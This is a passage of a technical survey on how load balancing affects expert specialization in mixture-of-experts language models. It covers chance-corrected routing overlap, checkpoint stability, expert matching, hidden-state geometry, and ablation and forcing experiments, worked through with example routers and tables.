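With equal loads, every expert's selection probability pₑ is k/E, so two unrelated tokens share k²/E experts on average, or a fraction k/E of their selections. For 8 of 64 experts, that is 12.5%. If eight of the experts instead have a selection probability of one half, they take four of a token's eight selections on average, and the other 56 share the remaining four equally, with a probability of 1/14 each. The expected number of shared experts is then 8 × 0.25 + 56/196 = 2.29, or 28.6% of eight, so uneven loads alone more than double the overlap between unrelated tokens.

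Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, correct for chance with

corrected overlap = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical sets. An observed fraction of 40% becomes 0.31 in the evenly loaded model above and 0.16 in the uneven one. They use k²/E as the expected number, which is right only for equal loads. An analyst comparing balancing regimes should calculate Σ pₑ² from the measured frequencies. For two checkpoints or models with probabilities pₑ and qₑ, the expected number is Σ pₑqₑ.

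The invented routers show why the correction matters. The table assumes that tokens within a domain select their experts independently.

| Router | Two random tokens share an expert | Two tokens from one domain share an expert | Corrected overlap within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 52% | 0.36 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| C | 83% | 84% | 0.06 |

Router C looks by far the most consistent within a domain, but almost all of its overlap is due to the one busy expert.

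### The same word in different contexts

Early evidence suggested that experts specialize in particular words regardless of context. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained and studied a series of open models with up to 34 billion parameters. In a layer with 32 experts, word fragments such as "ed" and "an" went to the same few experts regardless of the surrounding text. "Have", "has" and "had" shared one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" shared another. Most experts showed no preference for a domain. The researchers called this pattern context-independent specialization. They also found it in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, and attributed its absence there to upcycling.

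However, "ed" usually marks the past tense, so a router that responded to grammatical function would also treat most occurrences of "ed" alike. The OpenMoE models were also weak. The eight-billion-parameter version scored about 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that OpenMoE's pattern came from insufficient training. In gpt-oss-20b, they compared the experts selected for "apple" in everyday text and in a programming context. The overlap was high in the first layer and fell in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. Context should matter more with depth, because each layer's attention adds information from the surrounding text. These are single examples, though, and the overlap was not corrected for chance.

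Olson and colleagues tested context more systematically by applying their word-sense comparison to 1,000 pairs of sentences. They asked each model to define the word in its context and recorded which experts it selected. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, and in two Mixtral models, corrected overlap was lower when the word had different senses than when it had the same sense. The gap was widest in the intermediate layers. Mixtral therefore routes a word partly by its meaning, even though its domain frequencies are nearly flat.

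Olson and colleagues also found a larger gap in larger models and concluded that semantic specialization appears with scale. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's larger number of experts could be the cause.

Two senses of a word may also share fewer experts simply because the model is about to predict different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated the share of a token's occurrences that went to a given expert in OLMoE-1B-7B, first for the current token and then for the token the model predicted next. In later layers, routing followed the predicted token more closely. A model asked to define "bank", for example, is about to write different words for each sense. Comparing only cases with the same predicted token would control for this.

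### Different words for one concept

An expert that responds to particular words should fail the reverse test, which keeps the concept the same and changes the word. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) approached this test by splitting each token's vector into two perpendicular parts. One part lies in the subspace that the router's matrix can respond to, which has at most one dimension per expert. This part alone determines the router's scores.

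In six models, classifiers predicted a token's identity, language and position more accurately from the part of its hidden state that the router cannot use than from the part it can. The difference was largest in the middle layers. Some of this difference could be due to the usable part having far fewer dimensions.

Ye and colleagues then recorded each token's highest-scoring expert in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that followed the same path, meaning the same sequence of experts. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon's path differed visibly depending on whether it appeared in a Python type annotation, before a list or explanation, or in a time of day.

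To check that the router's part of the vector was responsible, Ye and colleagues clustered tokens by each part separately. Ten tokens sampled from a cluster included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the clustering used the router's part and 1.1 when it used the rest. This is good evidence that routing can group different words by function, but it concerns combinations of experts. Ye and colleagues still describe single experts as responding to unrelated concepts. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so sharing a path is a very strict criterion for grouping tokens.

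Translations can also be used to test whether routing depends on concepts. Bandarkar and colleagues compared parallel passages and found that languages shared the most experts in the middle layers, as expected if it does. Closely related languages such as Bengali and Assamese still had more similar routing there than more distantly related ones such as Bengali and French. Shared vocabulary or grammar may therefore explain part of the overlap, although the researchers found that language relationships accounted for only a small part of the overall trends.

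Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took whole solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. The sets for solutions to the same question by different reasoning models had a Jaccard overlap of about 60%, roughly the same as for solutions to different questions by one reasoning model. The overlap was considerably higher for two solutions to the same question by the same reasoning model. Each comparison was within a single mixture-of-experts model, so the 60% does not measure whether different mixture-of-experts models have similar experts.

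They conclude that how an author solves a problem can affect routing as much as the problem does. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the problem has no effect. Showing that would require pairs that differ in both author and question, and they changed only one factor at a time. The 60% is also hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets. Random sets would have a Jaccard overlap of about 67% if each contained 80% of the experts, but only about 33% if each contained half.

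Routing consistency can also differ between the prompt and the answer. The same researchers compared pairs of requests in Ling-mini, such as one concept explained in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. As it wrote its answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

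In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used the same experts until the model began to answer. The researchers suspect that these layers were already preparing the fixed opening of every answer. Removing the chat formatting reduced the overlap, and another model without this kind of reasoning output did not show a comparable overlap. A consistency test should therefore cover generated text as well as prompts.

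### The same input at different checkpoints

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how early routing settles with router saturation, the average shared-expert fraction between a checkpoint and the end of pretraining:

saturation(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Aᵢ(t) ∩ Aᵢ(T)| / k

Here Aᵢ(t) is the set of experts that token i selects at checkpoint t, T is the final checkpoint, and N is the number of tokens. In OLMoE-1B-7B, saturation was up to about 60% very early in pretraining and up to about 80% when pretraining was 40% complete. Random selection would give 12.5% under equal loads. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was by far the slowest.

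*FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports saturation above 70% in most layers halfway through training. In that model, the few highest-ranked experts were more stable than the full set of eight, whereas in OLMoE the single highest-ranked expert settled more slowly than the full set.

Some studies compare consecutive checkpoints instead of comparing each checkpoint with the final one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) does this for each token's highest-scoring expert. Its checkpoints were 200 steps apart in some runs and 1,000 in others, and it compares only runs with the same spacing, since a router has less time to change over a shorter interval.

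The balancing rule can affect how consistent routing is between checkpoints. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules. In the first, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from a pool. In the second, a token goes to every expert whose running score threshold it exceeds. The threshold rule was more consistent than selection from pools of about 2,000 tokens for every pair of checkpoints, and its consistency was close to that of selection from pools of 64,000. Both rules keep loads nearly equal, so chance overlap probably doesn't explain the gap. Selection from a small pool may be less stable because the score a token needs depends heavily on which other tokens are present.

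When routing settles early in training, the effects of load balancing can persist after the balancing stops. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE without its load-balancing loss, and the distribution of tokens over experts hardly changed.

Xue and colleagues found that the routing of the tokens "ed" and "an" barely changed between checkpoints, even after changes to the training data and objective. But as in OLMoE, the neurons inside the experts changed more than the experts' overall importance. Between neighboring OpenMoE checkpoints, Zhou and colleagues report a median rank correlation of 0.84 for neurons and 0.92 for whole experts.

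### Matching experts between models

Expert numbers are consistent within a training run but arbitrary between runs. As *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) explains, reordering a layer's experts together with the corresponding parts of its router leaves the model's output unchanged. If Router A's experts were renumbered as 2, 3, 4 and 1, the copy's measured agreement with the original would be zero, even though every token would still go to the same expert.

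An analyst has to match experts before comparing runs. One method is to run both models on the same text and count how often expert i in the first model and expert j in the second process the same token. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total count. *PRISM* (2026) describes using this algorithm on a vision model that learns from several existing models, called teachers. After matching, runs with different random seeds broadly agreed on which experts were used for which teacher, and the pattern was clearest in the early and middle layers.

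Choosing the best pairing of experts raises the agreement score even for unrelated models. Two unrelated top-1 routers, each with two equally loaded experts, agree on half of all tokens by chance. On a sample of 100 tokens, the better of the two possible pairings would show about 54% agreement. With 64 experts, there are far more pairings to choose from, so it is safer to match experts on one set of texts and measure agreement on another.

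Matching experts one-to-one between models also fails if one model handles a concept with a single expert and another divides it between two. The mutual information between the two models' expert selections avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered. High mutual information shows only that the models divide tokens similarly, whether by word or by concept.

### Hidden-state geometry as an explanation

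Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialization comes from the geometry of the hidden states, the vectors that reach each router. If P is the router's matrix and h a token's hidden state, the raw scores of two tokens differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ), and

‖P(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

where ‖P‖ is the most by which P can stretch a vector. Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must therefore receive nearly the same scores. Their first proposition sharpens this bound by separating the directions in which hidden states vary most from the rest.

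In five models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, as the bound requires, but tokens with dissimilar hidden states sometimes did too. Similarity is therefore sufficient for similar scores but not necessary, although the paper's abstract describes it as both. Tokens with similar scores can still be sent to different experts when experts are nearly tied. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

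Their second proposition concerns load balancing. It writes each hidden state as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and the individual parts ξᵢ average to zero. A simplified balancing loss penalizes the squared distance between the average softmax scores and 1/E. If raw scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average score of expert e is approximately

1/E + (1/E) · [(Pμ)ₑ − average of Pμ over all experts]

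The tokens' individual parts cancel in the average, so the loss is near its minimum only if Pμ is nearly the same for every expert. Adding the same amount to every expert's score does not change the routing, so a router trained on this loss would stop responding to what all the tokens have in common.

This could explain the effect of balancing scope. If the loss covers a single legal document, μ includes what legal tokens have in common, and the loss trains the router to ignore it. If the loss covers a varied batch, those shared legal features are in the tokens' individual parts instead and can still affect routing.

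The proof applies only to a simplified loss acting alone, and only when the scores before softmax are small. Suppose expert 1 scores 10 higher than expert 2 on half of all tokens and 5 lower on the other half. The two experts' average softmax scores are almost equal, but the common component is still 2.5 higher for expert 1.

Results from real models give the proposition some support. In gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both trained with a balancing loss, the routers responded less to the main shared direction than to the next ones. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, trained without this loss, did not show this suppression. However, they were also trained with the optimizer Muon instead of AdamW, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of balancing.

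The geometric account explains specialization more than it refutes it. If medical texts have similar hidden states, the bound implies that they will tend to share experts. The researchers found that hidden states were less similar between web texts and mathematical texts than within each collection, which would account for differences in expert use between domains. But their results count against treating an expert's topic as something the router adds to the hidden states.

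However, the claim that specialization comes from the hidden states and not from the routing is too strong. The bound holds for any linear router, including an untrained one. Experiments by Gopinath and colleagues with an untrained router, and by Hou and Yurtsever with expert biases set to zero, indicate that the router's training and balancing also affect specialization.

The experts also adapt to the router. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that experts in OLMoE tended to have larger internal activations on tokens where the router gave them high scores. In a model trained without a balancing loss, this correlation was stronger than in a control that shuffled the pairing of experts with router vectors.

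Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make a stronger case when they warn that similarity between hidden states need not follow human categories. Whether it does needs testing, and the answer may differ between the whole hidden state and the part the router uses. Ye and colleagues' method could test this in two models that differ only in balancing scope. If narrow balancing only stops the router from responding to domain, a classifier should still recognize the domain from the whole hidden state but do worse from the part the router uses.

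## Removing or forcing experts to test what they do

Ablation tests whether a model needs an expert by removing the expert while the model runs and measuring what changes. Routing tables and consistency tests can't show this because they only describe which tokens an expert receives. Probes, like those in *The Expert Strikes Back*, can show that an expert's neurons carry information about a concept, but not whether the model needs the expert. Researchers can also do the reverse of ablation and force an expert to run on tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere.

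### Ways to remove or force an expert

To ablate an expert, the analyst first runs the full model on labeled text and records the loss for each token. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The analyst then repeats the run without that expert and subtracts each token's first loss from its second. A positive difference means removing the expert made the prediction worse.

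Researchers can remove an expert in more than one way. Suppose the top-2 layer from the first section, with raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, applies the softmax only to the selected experts.

| Intervention | Experts that run | Their weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Zero the output of expert 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Zero it and rescale the remaining scores | 2 | 1.00 |
| Block the selection of expert 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
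| Force expert 4 by adding 4 to its raw score | 4 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

Zeroing measures what the expert contributes, but it also shrinks the layer's output, and later layers may work poorly with outputs of a size that was rare in training. Rescaling restores the total weight, but here it makes expert 2's weight almost four times as large. Blocking measures only the part of the contribution that the next-ranked expert can't replace. In a model with expert-bias balancing, the biases affect which expert is next, so they can change the result of a blocking test even if the experts stay the same.

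Forcing has a similar complication, because an expert's weight depends on how it is forced. Adding 4 to the raw score of expert 4 gets it selected and gives it a weight of 0.73. If the addition affected only selection, as a balancing bias does, expert 4 would run with a weight of 0.05.

The damage from removing experts also depends on how the model was trained. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that restricts each document to a pool of experts, so that users can later run it with only some of them. When every pool had the same size, the model did poorly with subsets of any other size, so its developers had to vary the pool size at random. An ordinary model is never trained with experts missing, so part of any change in loss may come from running it in a way it wasn't trained for.

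### A table of loss changes and a selectivity score

Repeating the ablation for each expert gives a table laid out like the table of counts. The cell Δ(e, l) is the average loss change on tokens with label l when expert e is missing. An expert that matters for one concept should have one large value in its row. For a target label l, the difference is

d(e, l) = Δ(e, l) − (average of Δ(e, m) over the other labels m)

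and selectivity compares it with the same difference for control experts:

selectivity(e, l) = d(e, l) − (average of d(c, l) over the controls c)

Suppose that removing an expert raises the loss by 0.050 nats on legal text and by 0.010 on other text, while removing a control expert raises it by 0.015 and 0.010. The selectivity is then 0.040 − 0.005 = 0.035 nats. The controls are necessary because some labels are more sensitive than others to the removal of experts in general, and removing almost any expert might raise the loss slightly more on legal text than on other text.

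A control expert should come from the same layer as the target expert and process about as many of the same tokens. Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked single experts in their small model and compared them with experts chosen at random. Blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 34%, and blocking one for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect. But each token goes to only four of a layer's 1,024 experts per routing step, so a random expert would probably not have run on these prompts. The comparison shows that the chosen experts affect the output, but a control that also ran on these prompts would have better tested whether the effect is selective.

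Rewriting the output of the place-name expert gave a more convincing result than blocking it. The probability of place names fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on the others. However, each expert in this model can add only a single direction to the token's vector, which makes clean effects far more likely than in a large model.

### How often an expert runs and how much it matters when it does

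If removing an expert affects only the tokens that would have selected it, its loss change splits exactly into two factors:

Δ(e, l) = p(e | l) · δ(e, l)

The first is the domain frequency, the share of the label's tokens that select the expert. The second, δ(e, l), is the average loss change on those tokens. (The split is only approximate when an analyst removes the expert from a whole text, because attention carries the effect to later tokens.)

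Uneven loads inflate the share of tokens that select a heavily used expert, and with it the effect of removing that expert. Suppose two models each contain an expert that does the same work. Removing it raises the loss by 0.10 nats on each legal token it processes and by 0.04 nats on each other token it processes. In the first model, which is evenly balanced, 10% of the tokens in every domain select the expert, so the average loss rises by 0.010 nats on legal text and 0.004 on other text. In the second, which is weakly balanced, 50% select it, and the increases are 0.050 and 0.020. The difference between legal and other text is five times as large in the second model, although the expert is no more specialized there.

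The invented routers show how far the two factors can diverge. In the table, removing an expert from Router A or C raises loss by an assumed 0.10 nats per token in every domain. In Router B, removing expert 1 raises loss by an assumed 0.20 nats per token in domain 1 and 0.05 elsewhere.

| Router and expert | Loss change in domain 1 | Loss change in the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, expert 1 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
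| B, expert 1 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| C, expert 1 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.012 |

Router C's busy expert has the largest loss changes of the three because it processes nearly everything. In Router A, the difference only repeats what the domain frequencies already showed. Ablation adds new information only for Router B, where all the routing counts are flat but the expert matters four times as much per token in domain 1. An expert trained under narrow balancing could behave this way if it used separate neurons for separate subjects, and no metric based on counts would detect it.

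A comparison between balancing regimes therefore needs both factors, because a low first factor can hide a strong second one. This happened when Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked their experts for cardinal numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover". The blocking changed almost nothing because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

The second factor, δ, is less reliable for a rarely used expert because it averages over few tokens. It also covers only the tokens routed to the expert, which may differ between models. If one router sends an expert only the hardest legal tokens, δ can be high because those tokens are hard.

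### Whether routing statistics predict the effect of removal

Many methods for shrinking a model rank its experts by a routing statistic and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using four statistics: how often an expert runs, the average size of its activations, how much that size varies, and its average gate score when selected.

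For each statistic and layer, the test used 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Among the experts each token was routed to, it compared the change in loss from zeroing the expert with the highest value of the statistic with the change from zeroing the one with the lowest. If the statistic is a good guide to an expert's importance, removing the highest-valued expert should usually increase the loss more.

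Engmann and colleagues ran 60 tests across five layers in each of three models, and none showed a reliable effect. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and all 60 values were below 0.23. For an effect to count as reliable, a t-test and a rank-based test had to agree, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

As a check on the method, they then ranked the experts by their gate scores for that token. They accept one effect from this ranking, in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.37). If the differences followed a normal distribution, removing the expert with the higher gate score would have done more harm at about 59% of positions. Even this predictor is therefore weak, and an analyst can't know the gate scores before running the model.

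The one success and the 60 failures differ less than they appear to. The strongest of the 60 effects, at d = 0.222, passed the t-test (p = 0.002), but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because the rank-based test gave p = 0.036. The effect they accepted also missed its threshold of 0.01 on the rank-based test (p = 0.019). Of the 60 effects, 44 were positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation size, whereas chance alone would make about half positive. Activation size may have a real association with importance, but its average d of about 0.06 is far too small to identify which expert matters.

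The test also covers only one of the two factors, how much an expert matters each time it runs. Both experts in each comparison had been selected for the same token, so frequency of use could not affect the result. Deleting a busy expert can still do more harm than deleting a rarely used one, because it affects more tokens. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a busy expert also matters more each time it runs.

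Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from OLMoE, starting with the expert that had the highest gate score. The table gives the average change in loss, in nats, over 500 positions, with layers numbered from 0.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

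In the early and middle layers the researchers tested, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%. They conclude that pruning methods succeed in these layers because almost any choice of which experts to remove is harmless. They removed experts from only one layer at a time, though, so the result doesn't show that a model could lose seven eighths of its experts in all of these layers at once.

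Averages also hide a small number of severe cases. The median loss change was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, including the last. But at the worst 5% of positions in the last layer, losing seven experts raised the loss by more than 2.6 nats, dividing the probability of the correct token by about 14. If those positions shared a concept, the increases would be good evidence of specialization. Engmann and colleagues did not sort the tokens by label, so their results measure the experts' importance in general, not their alignment with concepts.

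They used a single corpus, and their main tests removed one expert at one position. They measured only the prediction made at that position, which would miss an expert that stores something for later tokens to use. They also did not vary the balancing rule. The load-balancing coefficients of OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE differ by a factor of ten, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Why a small effect is ambiguous

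Removing an expert may have little effect because the expert does little, because it rarely runs, or because other parts of the model can do the same work. Suppose that two identical experts process all legal text between them. If either one is blocked, its tokens go to the other and the loss stays the same, but blocking both raises the loss by 0.30 nats. Testing only one expert at a time would make it seem that neither plays a role in processing legal text.

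If experts can cover for each other, removing them together should have a larger effect than the sum of removing each one separately. Ternovtsii and Bilak found no sign of this among similar experts: blocking the time-word expert along with up to 99 of its neighbors had no more effect than blocking it alone. In OLMoE's early layers, the other selected experts can't be the main backup, because seven of the eight were removed. Either later layers compensate, or these early layers contribute little to the prediction at a single position.

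*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) used ablation to compare the redundancy of experts in two models with the same loss on the Pile, 1.808. The new model had one shared expert and 63 small routed experts, of which each token selected seven. The comparison model followed an older design, GShard, and had 16 large experts, of which each token selected two. For each token, DeepSeek's engineers blocked the highest-scoring share of experts and let the router choose from the rest. As that share increased, the loss rose faster in the new model, and they concluded that its experts were harder to replace.

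This is reasonable evidence, because the models started from the same loss and the new one could still use its shared expert. But it concerns architecture, not load balancing. It also shows only that the replacements did worse, which could happen whether the experts had divided the text by subject, by word or in some way people wouldn't recognize.

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested a larger DeepSeekMoE model that selects six routed experts. Keeping only the expert with the highest gate score raised perplexity by about 5%. This is compatible with the DeepSeek engineers' result, though it seems to be the opposite, because the engineers removed the top experts and Chaudhari and colleagues kept the top one. *MoE Lens* also reports cosine similarities of up to 0.95 between the layer's result with one expert and its result with six. These similarities are less informative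 than the perplexity because both results include the same incoming vector, which would make them similar even if the experts' outputs were not.

Shared experts can also soften the effect of blocking a routed expert. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that blocking one routed expert in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has shared experts, lowered the share of cases with the correct answer in the top ten from 0.85 to 0.82. In OLMoE, which has none, blocking a critical expert lowered the mean reciprocal rank by over 30%. Part of the gap between the models may come from the different measures. Mean reciprocal rank is much more sensitive, because an answer that slips from first to second place loses half its score but stays in the top ten.

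Load balancing itself may change how redundant experts are. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) reports that the usual balancing loss makes experts more redundant, because nearly uniform scores let small changes in the input send similar tokens to different experts. The researchers did not test this by removing experts, because they considered that method too coarse and too computationally demanding.

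*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) varied the strength of a balancing penalty in a toy model with 16 linear experts, then kept only the experts with the largest learned weights. Without the penalty, the model needed about as many experts as had generated the data. With strong balancing, it needed nearly all 16. The data contained no more structure, so the extra experts were necessary only because balancing had given each of them a share of the work. If language models behave similarly, a strongly balanced model could lose more performance when an average expert is removed without being any more specialized.

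### Why a large effect need not concern a concept

Removing a few specific experts can severely damage a model's performance. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that removing three specific experts of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.7 to 59.9. Removing randomly chosen experts left it at 8.7. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts cut the average score on five reasoning and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%.

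These experts produce a few extremely large values that persist through later layers. The values sustain attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Su and colleagues found the same experts whether the input was web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code, so these experts play a mechanical role whatever the subject.

Removing the three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its accuracy from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 79.5% to 76.1% on a set of easy science questions. This difference isn't enough to show that the experts specialize in mathematics. GSM8K requires a long chain of correct steps, so any general damage to the model is likely to hurt accuracy on it more. Removing random experts doesn't control for this, because it does no damage at all. A better control would damage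 the model about as much in an unspecific way, for instance with noise, to show how easily accuracy drops on each task.

The shared expert in DeepSeekMoE also shows that an expert can matter without having a routing preference. It processes every token, yet disabling it and letting each token select one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, give the two properties separate names. A domain expert is one that the router favors on a domain, and a driver expert is one with a strong influence on the output. An expert can be both. Their score for domain experts is

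(1 − H) · A

where A is the domain frequency and H is the average of −g log g over the expert's gate scores g. To find driver experts, they changed the router's raw scores by one unit and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The distinction is useful, but both scores have flaws. H is meant to be low when the router is certain, but −g log g is also low when g is close to zero. A gate score of 0.01 gives 0.05 nats and a gate score of 0.37 gives 0.37 nats, so an expert that the layer barely uses counts as the more certain choice. H also doesn't compare domains, so Router C's busy expert would do well in all of them. The driver score measures how sensitive a prediction is to a change in routing, not the effect of losing an expert, and a prediction can change a lot without getting worse.

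Hu and colleagues then weakened each group by multiplying its raw scores by a factor such as 0.8. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Math, unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened | MMLU, unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1 | 78.1 | 75.2 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
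| Qwen-MoE | 81.2 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 59.1 |

Weakening the driver experts harmed mathematics performance more than weakening the domain experts in all three models, but on MMLU the domain experts mattered more in two of the three. So a domain does not always depend most on the experts it uses most. The exact sizes of these effects deserve some caution because there is no comparison with randomly chosen experts. Strengthening either group also gave identical mathematics scores, to four digits, in all three models, which looks like a reporting error.

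### Groups of experts and single facts

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used much narrower labels, each a single fact. They asked two models each question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts with higher gate scores in the languages where the model answered correctly. They found about 20 such experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of roughly 6,000. They then blocked these experts and asked again. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

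| Experts blocked | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is a good control, because if the experts were important for answering questions in general, removing those found for another question should have done nearly as much damage. But the method selects experts that the model uses heavily on the question being tested, and the experts found for other questions probably ran less often on it. Some of the gap may therefore come from frequency of use. Control experts with equal gate scores on the same question would show how much.

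Answers also changed from wrong to right in about 4% of cases, more than the variation between repeated runs. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that the model can reach an answer by another route when they block the usual one. When this happens for an answer that was already correct, the blocked experts look unimportant even though the model normally relies on them. Blocking also worked less well for facts that the model got right in more than 80% of the languages. The method may therefore find experts mainly for knowledge that the model recalls less reliably.

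A whole expert may also be too large a unit to remove, because removing it would mix the effects of its different neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons in the routed experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those that contributed most on sample texts. When the samples covered eleven domains, the model scored 4.0 on MBPP, a programming test. When they covered only the five domains that involve writing an answer, it scored 66.8 with the same number of neurons.

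### Forcing tokens onto a chosen path

Forcing the model to use an expert tests whether that expert is enough to produce a concept, while removing the expert tests whether it is necessary. Ye and colleagues found that single experts respond to unrelated things, but that sequences of experts across layers group tokens by meaning. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) therefore forced whole sequences in *What MoE Routing Controls*.

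To build a path for religion in Qwen3-30B-A3B, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and noted the most common top-ranked expert in each layer. While the model generated text, they added 8 to the raw scores of these experts in 16 middle layers. As a control, they did the same with a random expert in each layer.

Forcing paths associated with the form of the text strongly affected the output. When a colon that normally introduces a data type in code was made to take the path of a colon in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% without intervention to 79%, about a ninefold increase. Athmaram and colleagues describe this as 44 times the result for a random path, but the random path lowered the share to 2%.

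Paths for concepts changed the model's predictions much more than the text it wrote. Averaged over 60 neutral prompts, a religion path built from Chinese words made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as a random path did, though their probability was still only 0.8%. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model can't just have been repeating the words used to build the path. A money path raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but their share of the written text stayed near 1%, no higher than with a random path.

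One reason may be that digits make further digits more likely. Forcing the clock-time path for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. A single religious word may not make more religious words likely in the same way.

Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly. Law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Athmaram and colleagues also measured every concept's words under every path, which gives the forcing version of the expert-by-label table. The religion path raised religion words most, by 2.59 in log-odds, and the money path raised money words most, by 1.16. But the nature path raised religion words by 1.67 and lowered nature words by 0.40. Religion words apparently rise under several interventions, so an analyst who measured only them could have concluded that the nature path had a religious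 meaning.

The intervention also gives the forced experts unusually high gate scores. The top-ranked expert normally has a score of about 0.42, and the added 8 raised it to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the score to 0.42 before rescaling, religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as without intervention, although the increase on a second word list was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts had no such effect at any score, so the effect depends on which expert runs.

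Comparisons between models have the same problem. Two models can respond differently to the same intervention because they weight experts differently, whatever those experts have learned. OLMoE does not rescale its selected gate scores, so the added 8 raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. The clock-time path had no effect on the text until Athmaram and colleagues restored the normal total, after which the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%.

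Finally, they removed experts that the model itself had selected, one expert in one layer at a time, and compared each removal with that of a matched control. Removing a religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control did, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. The difference shrank to 0.09 points when controls were matched by output size, and neither result is reliable. The two experiments can't be compared directly, because the forcing experiment changed 16 layers and the removal experiment changed only one. Removing a whole path during normal use would be a fairer test of whether the model depends on it.

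## Comparing models balanced in different ways

The table lists the main metrics for the three invented routers. The last column lists Router B's metrics for word classes instead of domains, assuming each class makes up a quarter of every sequence and has its own expert.

| Measure | Router A | Router B | Router C | Router B, by word class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
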